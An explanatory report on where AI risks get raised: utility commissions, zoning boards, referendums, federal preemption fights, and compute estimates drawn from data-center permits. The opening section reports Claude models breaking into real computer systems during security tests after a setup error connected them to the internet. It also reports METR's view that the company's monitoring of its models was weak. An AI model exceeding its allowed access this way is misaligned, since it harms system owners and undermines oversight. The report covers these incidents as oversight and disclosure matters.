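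METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

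Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback.

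METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a stronger reason for secrecy than the one Entergy's allies gave for Meta's contracts in Louisiana. Publishing details of how a company speeds up its research could help its competitors move faster, which would increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. The argument is also very convenient for a company with trade secrets. METR could at least disclose which of its conclusions depended on evidence it couldn't publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's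 Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

Outside scrutiny has also led a company to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case there, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

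California's law might not have required Anthropic to report these cases. The law generally defines a critical incident as one involving death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test, and these cases happened during tests. The public knows about them largely because Anthropic chose to look and to publish what it found.

These disclosures have reached Congress. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter testified by invitation, as witnesses at congressional hearings usually do. Still, senators could ask about a model's behavior without first connecting it to noise or electric bills.

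### A citizens' panel in Belgium

In 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, it asked a cross-section of the public to study AI and work out a common view, which none of these processes did. Organizers chose 60 residents by lot to reflect the country's diversity. Over three weekends between February and April, the participants heard from experts, discussed AI in small groups and wrote recommendations. They generally welcomed AI as a tool under human control and asked for safeguards and better public education about AI.

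A lottery avoids the main weakness of the Action Plan consultation, in which artists and writers wrote far more often than people with other concerns. It also reaches people who would never attend a council meeting. But even if everyone invited agreed to come, a random sample of 60 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large to measure public opinion precisely. The panel is better evidence of what ordinary people recommend once they have learned about a subject and discussed it.

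The panel had little effect on policy. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, before the panel had finished. The organizers also hoped to influence the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years, but the agenda that leaders adopted in June treats AI mainly as a technology in which Europe should build its own capacity. Residents of Port Washington voted on tax districts without the three weekends with experts that the panel had, but their vote bound their council.

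### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In the United States, the argument over electricity bills has moved into national policy more easily than any other part of the data center disputes. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to supply or pay for the new generation their data centers need, to cover grid upgrades, and to pay for power reserved for them even if they don't use it.

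The pledge's terms are much the same as those consumer advocates sought in Wisconsin, but it is voluntary and leaves the details to utilities and states. A tariff binds every customer it covers, and a commission can rule on what "full cost" means. Oracle signed the pledge in March and sued over Wisconsin's credit rule in June. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because a company can promise to pay and still object to posting collateral.

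As of December 2026, the pledge remains voluntary. It doesn't cover how the companies train or test AI, so they could keep every promise in it and still build faster than before.

### Bills for a national moratorium

A national moratorium would connect data centers to AI policy more directly. More than 200 environmental and community groups asked Congress for one in December 2025, mainly because of concerns about electricity, water and pollution. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers and privacy, and prevent harm to communities and the environment.

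The bill's sponsors cite higher electricity costs, as well as mass unemployment, the power of a few billionaires, and scientists' warnings that people could lose control of AI. Unlike a town council, Congress can consider all of these concerns and could pass the safety laws the bill calls for.

Groups that work mainly on AI risk have usually focused on AI models rather than data centers. PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has proposed an agreement that would limit training and move AI chips into monitored facilities. Other groups, including two of SB 53's sponsors, have focused on transparency laws. A ban on data center construction would serve some of these aims, but it would also block data centers that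 only run existing models, and companies could still train new models in the data centers they already have.

Figures from Epoch AI give a rough idea of a moratorium's effect. If companies could add no power but kept replacing old chips with new ones, whose efficiency improves 40% a year, the computing capacity of their existing sites would grow about 2.7-fold in three years. Over the same period, the computation used to train a frontier model would grow 125-fold if it continued its recent fivefold annual growth. A moratorium might therefore slow frontier training a great deal. But companies could move other work off their best chips, train models more efficiently, or build in countries without a ban.

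Congress has not passed the moratorium. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Some members of Congress want to slow AI development, and others have tried to stop states from regulating it. Companies asked for this in their Action Plan comments. Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning about a "patchwork of regulations" and Google's request that federal law preempt state laws on frontier models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the states' role.

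The House voted in May 2025 to block most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. The Action Plan then told federal agencies to consider limiting funds to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

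The order also called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but directed officials not to propose preempting state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Under that approach, a state could lose the power to require safety tests from OpenAI, but its towns could still refuse the company a building permit. That would give people who want a say over AI even more reason to take their complaints to a zoning board.

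In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC answered that the agency lacks that power. Colorado had already replaced its law in May with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the law since they passed it.

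The most serious attempt in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, whose June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, noted that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

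Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive order. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These are the subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, enforce general laws, and set rules for their own purchases.

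On November 19, Trahan proposed turning the bill's limit into a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. If Congress required incident reports within ten days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. It would be harder to compare a state law that requires faster reports with a federal law that requires better audits, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which protects people more.

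As of early December 2026, neither the executive order nor the White House's proposals had repealed any state AI law, and Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress begins and Democrats take control of the House.

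## Which risks each venue can bring to light

Formal AI processes deal with what a model might do, town councils deal with data center buildings, and utility commissions deal with electricity bills. A risk that one of these bodies can't handle doesn't automatically reach another that can.

### Eight risks in five venues

In the table, R means people can raise a risk, E means the body can weigh evidence about it, and A means the body has some power to act on it, whether or not it has used that power. The auction column includes cases at FERC, because the public can't comment in the auction itself.

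| Risk | Utility commission | Capacity auction | Zoning | Referendum | Formal AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bills | R, E, A: Wisconsin made data centers pay for new plants | R, E, A: FERC approved a price cap | R: the state commission, not Hermantown, sets rates | R, A: Monterey Park's ban, partly over rates | R, E, A: so far only a voluntary pledge |
| Stranded cost | R, E, A: Michigan made DTE absorb unpaid costs | R, E, A: FERC suspended the backstop plan | R, E, A for the site only: Google's decommissioning agreement in Hermantown | R, A for city money only: Port Washington's tax districts | R, E, A: the same pledge |
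| Power shortage | R, E, A: DTE must cut off the data center first | R, E, A: PJM's plan to buy extra capacity | R, A indirectly: Birmingham's pause on sites of 20 MW or more | R, A indirectly: Ohio bans on sites above 25 MW | R, E, A: the Action Plan's support for the grid |
| Local pollution and water use | R: testimony about gas plants in the Wisconsin tariff case | R: not an issue in FERC's June orders | R, E, A: well monitoring in Hermantown | R, A: Monterey Park's ban | R, E, A: the national moratorium bill, not passed |
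| Secrecy | R, E, A: Louisiana intervenors could read Meta's contracts, but ratepayers couldn't | R, E, A: PJM's stricter proof for demand forecasts | R, then a lawsuit: Hermantown's closed meetings | R, A: Port Washington's vote on large tax deals | R, E, A: California's published safety frameworks |
| Job loss from AI | R: irrelevant to the Wisconsin order | R: not an issue in FERC's June orders | R: Hermantown's vote was "not about AI" | R, A for the site only: Wilmington's rejected rezonings | R, E, A: the moratorium bill |
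| Misuse of models | R: an unanswered question about surveillance in Louisiana | R: same as for job loss | R: same as for job loss | R, A for the site only: same as for job loss | R, E, A: the EU code's assessment of cyberattacks |
| Loss of human control | R: no known speaker in these cases | R: same as for job loss | R: same as for job loss | R, A for the site only: same as for job loss | R, E, A: the European Commission can withdraw a model |

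The referendum column has no E because nobody has to test the evidence before a vote. A referendum is therefore the only local venue where fear of AI can lawfully decide the outcome. If most voters in Wilmington had rejected the rezonings because they feared superintelligence, the result would have been just as valid, but it would only have kept a data center off four parcels.

Secrecy comes up in every venue. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez 2026), a report for the consultancy Carbon Direct, lists 46 AI data centers that local opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. In the seven cases Gutierrez studied closely, using nearly 500 documents, opponents complained about nondisclosure agreements, undisclosed users and closed negotiations more consistently than about anything else. Opponents succeeded in all seven cases, and residents who lost may have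 objected to secrecy just as often, so the cases don't show that secrecy is a more effective complaint than water.

### What keeps a risk out

A resident might tell a utility commission that a model trained at a proposed data center could help criminals attack hospitals. The commissioners can listen, but they can't base their decision on that risk, because the law requires them to judge whether rates are reasonable.

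Even if the legislature changed the law to make the commission consider dangers from AI models, the resident's warning would still carry little weight without testimony that the company's lawyers could question. An expert giving that testimony would have to know which models the company plans to train, which the company keeps confidential. The commission's staff know how to audit a utility but not how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The company may not even have designed the model yet, since the commission decides on the power supply long before the computers are running. If the commissioners were convinced of the danger anyway, they could reject the contract or make the electricity more expensive, but they couldn't order a safety test.

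The resident therefore faces six barriers: legal scope, rules of evidence, confidentiality, lack of expertise, timing, and the lack of a remedy. Any of them can also keep out an ordinary risk.

Professor Jonathan Patz warned Wisconsin's commission about air pollution, but the case was about a tariff, and his concern fell outside its legal scope. The same commission had the authority to consider the problem of transmission costs and had a dollar estimate of it, but federal rules kept it from fully fixing the problem. In Louisiana, nobody doubted that Meta's guarantee was relevant, but the other parties couldn't read the legal opinion that supported it.

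A commission would also have to disregard a serious claim that has no source, such as a speaker's statement to Michigan legislators that rare cancers had risen 46%.

Georgia's new commissioners took office after their predecessors had already approved nearly 10,000 MW. Moratoriums can also come too late. In June 2026, Charlotte, North Carolina, paused new data centers for 150 days while officials studied their environmental effects. The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026) reports that residents had been campaigning against a data center beside a nature preserve. But the pause exempts projects with valid building permits and complete applications, so its effect on that data center depends on how far along the paperwork was.

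Lack of expertise is probably the easiest barrier to remove, because a public body can pay for advice. PJM hired consultants to forecast data center demand once bad forecasts became expensive. A zoning board has no reason to hire an AI safety expert, because it couldn't use the advice.

The formal AI processes have the widest legal scope, but they face some of the same barriers. Anthropic removed from a public assessment much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and California can't block a dangerous model's release.

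### How researchers use permits to track AI computing

Power and building records help outsiders find out how much computing power companies are installing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers combine these records with satellite images. The records contain almost nothing about the safety of AI models.

A data center normally needs an air permit for its diesel backup generators. The application lists their number and capacity, and often includes blueprints and the owner's name. Operators usually install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, so the total capacity gives a first estimate of that demand. The estimate is less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of new loads can provide some of the missing information.

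Epoch AI's researchers then use satellite images to identify the cooling equipment and count its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they found seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The estimate almost exactly matched the water flow listed in a permit. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its first estimate for Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

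Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, used a May 2025 document from Memphis's city utility to establish that xAI's first Colossus data center was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW.

Epoch AI's methods are public, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Small sites are easy to miss, and some local governments don't put their permits online. A county clerk who publishes an air permit therefore helps people well beyond the county follow the AI industry.

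### From 946 megawatts to training compute

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the power available to its computers at 946 MW in August 2026. An estimate of what the site could train takes four steps:

1. **Site power to computer power.** Utility filings usually give a site's total demand, including cooling. Epoch AI divides this by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A filing for 1,324 MW would therefore imply 946 MW for the computers.
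2. **Computer power to chips.** At Colossus 2, the AI servers use about 1.89 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment. That makes 2.15 kilowatts, so 946 MW can run about 440,000 chips.
3. **Chips to computing speed.** Each of these Nvidia chips can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. Together they reach 2.2 × 10²¹, as much as 1.1 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips.
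4. **Speed to a training run.** Suppose every chip works on a single model for 90 days and achieves 30% of its maximum speed. The total is 2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.30 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

The last step is the least certain. Ninety days is about how long OpenAI took to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The 30% is a round number that allows for the time chips lose waiting for data and recovering from faults. At 20% the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁷, and at 50% about 8.6 × 10²⁷. Measuring performance with 16-bit numbers, as Lee does to match GPT-4's training, would cut the result roughly in half.

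The largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. On these assumptions, Colossus 2 could train a model with ten times as much computation. It would pass 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply, in less than two days.

The figures for step 2 came from the prospectus for SpaceX's public share offering, not from a power filing. The prospectus lists 440,000 chips in three groups and the power they use. Without such a disclosure, Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would mean anywhere from about 310,000 to 620,000 chips. A search of Memphis's electricity records alone would have missed much of the site's power supply, because the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks it may have done so to get faster approval.

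These estimates also go out of date quickly. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it ahead of the New Carlisle site in Indiana. With that figure, the same calculation gives nearly 7 × 10²⁷ operations.

None of this identifies the model. Three companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Their shares of the site could change without changing how much power it uses. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the older Colossus site. That gave a different company control over what 340 MW of computers did, and a utility would have had no reason to hold a hearing about it.

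The estimate also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A single 90-day run on every chip is therefore an upper limit and unlikely in practice.

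A large AI data center may not serve a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Power records can't help anyone judge a developer's safeguards, because a company that tests its models for dangerous abilities may use as much electricity as one that doesn't.

### Do local refusals slow frontier AI?

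Local opposition has stopped some very large plans. Gutierrez found six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Only 15 of the 46 projects had disclosed their planned power, but those 15 total about 8.2 gigawatts, more than half of the 15.7 gigawatts available to the computers at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In November, Loudoun County, Virginia, known as the country's data center capital, paused approvals of data centers and substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*).

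But announcing a data center is much easier than building one. The 8.2 gigawatts are small compared with the more than 200 gigawatts waiting for power in Texas, and developers might have dropped some of the projects even without opposition.

The effect on AI also depends on what developers do next, and there are few long records of this. In Miklian's data, only 15 of the 487 projects with a full year of records faced an early restriction. In metro Atlanta, a developer gave up a data center and now plans homes on the site, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). That land is no longer available for AI computing, but the intended customer may have rented computers elsewhere.

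Companies usually win concessions by threatening to build somewhere else. Miklian points out that this threat is useless against officials who want the project to leave. These officials get what they want whether the developer cancels the project or moves it two counties away, but only a cancellation helps slow AI.

On-site power gives developers another way around delays, because they don't have to wait for the grid. Cleanview reports that xAI's first Colossus data center started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) give the construction time as 122 days. In autumn 2026, Memphis chose a short pause on data centers instead of a one-year moratorium (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). By then, both Colossus sites were operating.

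Companies are building abroad as well. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates will have the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips by 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. It also lists large sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. Local restrictions in the United States probably had little to do with this construction, because the record for the Emirates campus begins in June 2025 and local governments adopted nearly nine-tenths of their restrictions in 2026. About three-quarters of the data center capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was still in the United States, according to Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF.

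Extra local costs are unlikely to stop a company that can afford the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. If a town and its utility demanded another $1 billion, the total would rise by less than 3%. A year's delay would probably hurt the company more, because competitors would have newer models by then.

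Total capacity has kept growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, when that computing power grew roughly sixfold, but it began to slow well before most of the local restrictions.

At this rate of growth, even large losses of new capacity cause fairly short delays. If refusals eliminated a tenth of new capacity everywhere and nobody replaced it, the industry would reach any given level of quarterly additions about six weeks late. The delay would be a little under four months if refusals eliminated a quarter, and nine months if they eliminated half. These figures assume that growth otherwise continues at the same pace, which it may not if good sites with enough power become scarce.

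The global figures so far show no sign that local refusals have slowed frontier AI. It is too early to rule this out, because the chips sold in 2026 mostly go into buildings that officials approved before the wave of restrictions. Any effect should appear in 2027 and 2028. A refusal could also matter more to one developer than to the industry, because a company that planned to train its next model at a particular campus can't quickly replace the site.

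### The five tests applied

The ratings in this table are judgments about the cases covered here, and a different commission or council might do better or worse.

| Test | Utility commission | Capacity auction | Zoning | Referendum | Formal AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people can take part | Partly; questioning witnesses takes a lawyer | Poor | Good | Good for local voters | Partly; mostly organizations |
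| They have the information they need | Good in Wisconsin, poor in Michigan | Partly | Poor | Partly | Partly |
| AI itself is on the agenda | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| People give reasons and get answers | Good in Wisconsin, poor in Michigan | Good at FERC, for those who can file | Poor | Poor | Good for the EU code, poor for the Action Plan |
| The outcome can change | Yes, on terms and costs | Yes, on rules and price | Yes, but often too late | Yes, if the vote is binding | Yes, but rarely because of the public |

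Open meetings don't give everyone an equal chance of success. Gutierrez compared the areas within three miles of the 46 sites with the rest of the country. The communities that had stopped or stalled a data center were close to the national average, though slightly whiter and richer. Poorer communities and those with more residents of color were almost absent. They may lose more often, organize less, or receive fewer proposals, and a list of successful campaigns can't show which. If developers move rejected projects to these places, a well-attended hearing in one town could make things worse for people in another who had no part in it.

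People lack different information in each venue. Hermantown's residents didn't know at first that anyone was planning a data center, while Michigan's ratepayers didn't have the full contract terms. In formal AI policy, the best evidence about what a model can do remains inside the company that built it.

The venues differ most in whether AI itself is on the agenda. A utility commission can examine Oracle's credit rating thoroughly without considering what OpenAI will do with the computers. Hermantown's council could not have cited a danger from future models as grounds for refusing Google's project. Congress and the European Commission can discuss that danger directly.

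The venues differ almost as much in how they combine answers to arguments with power over the outcome. Wisconsin's commission both explained its decision and changed the tariff. Voters in Port Washington changed their city's rules, but nobody had to answer their arguments, and they didn't have to answer the business groups' arguments. In the EU, the chairs explained their changes to the code, but the civil society groups that objected had no vote to block those changes.
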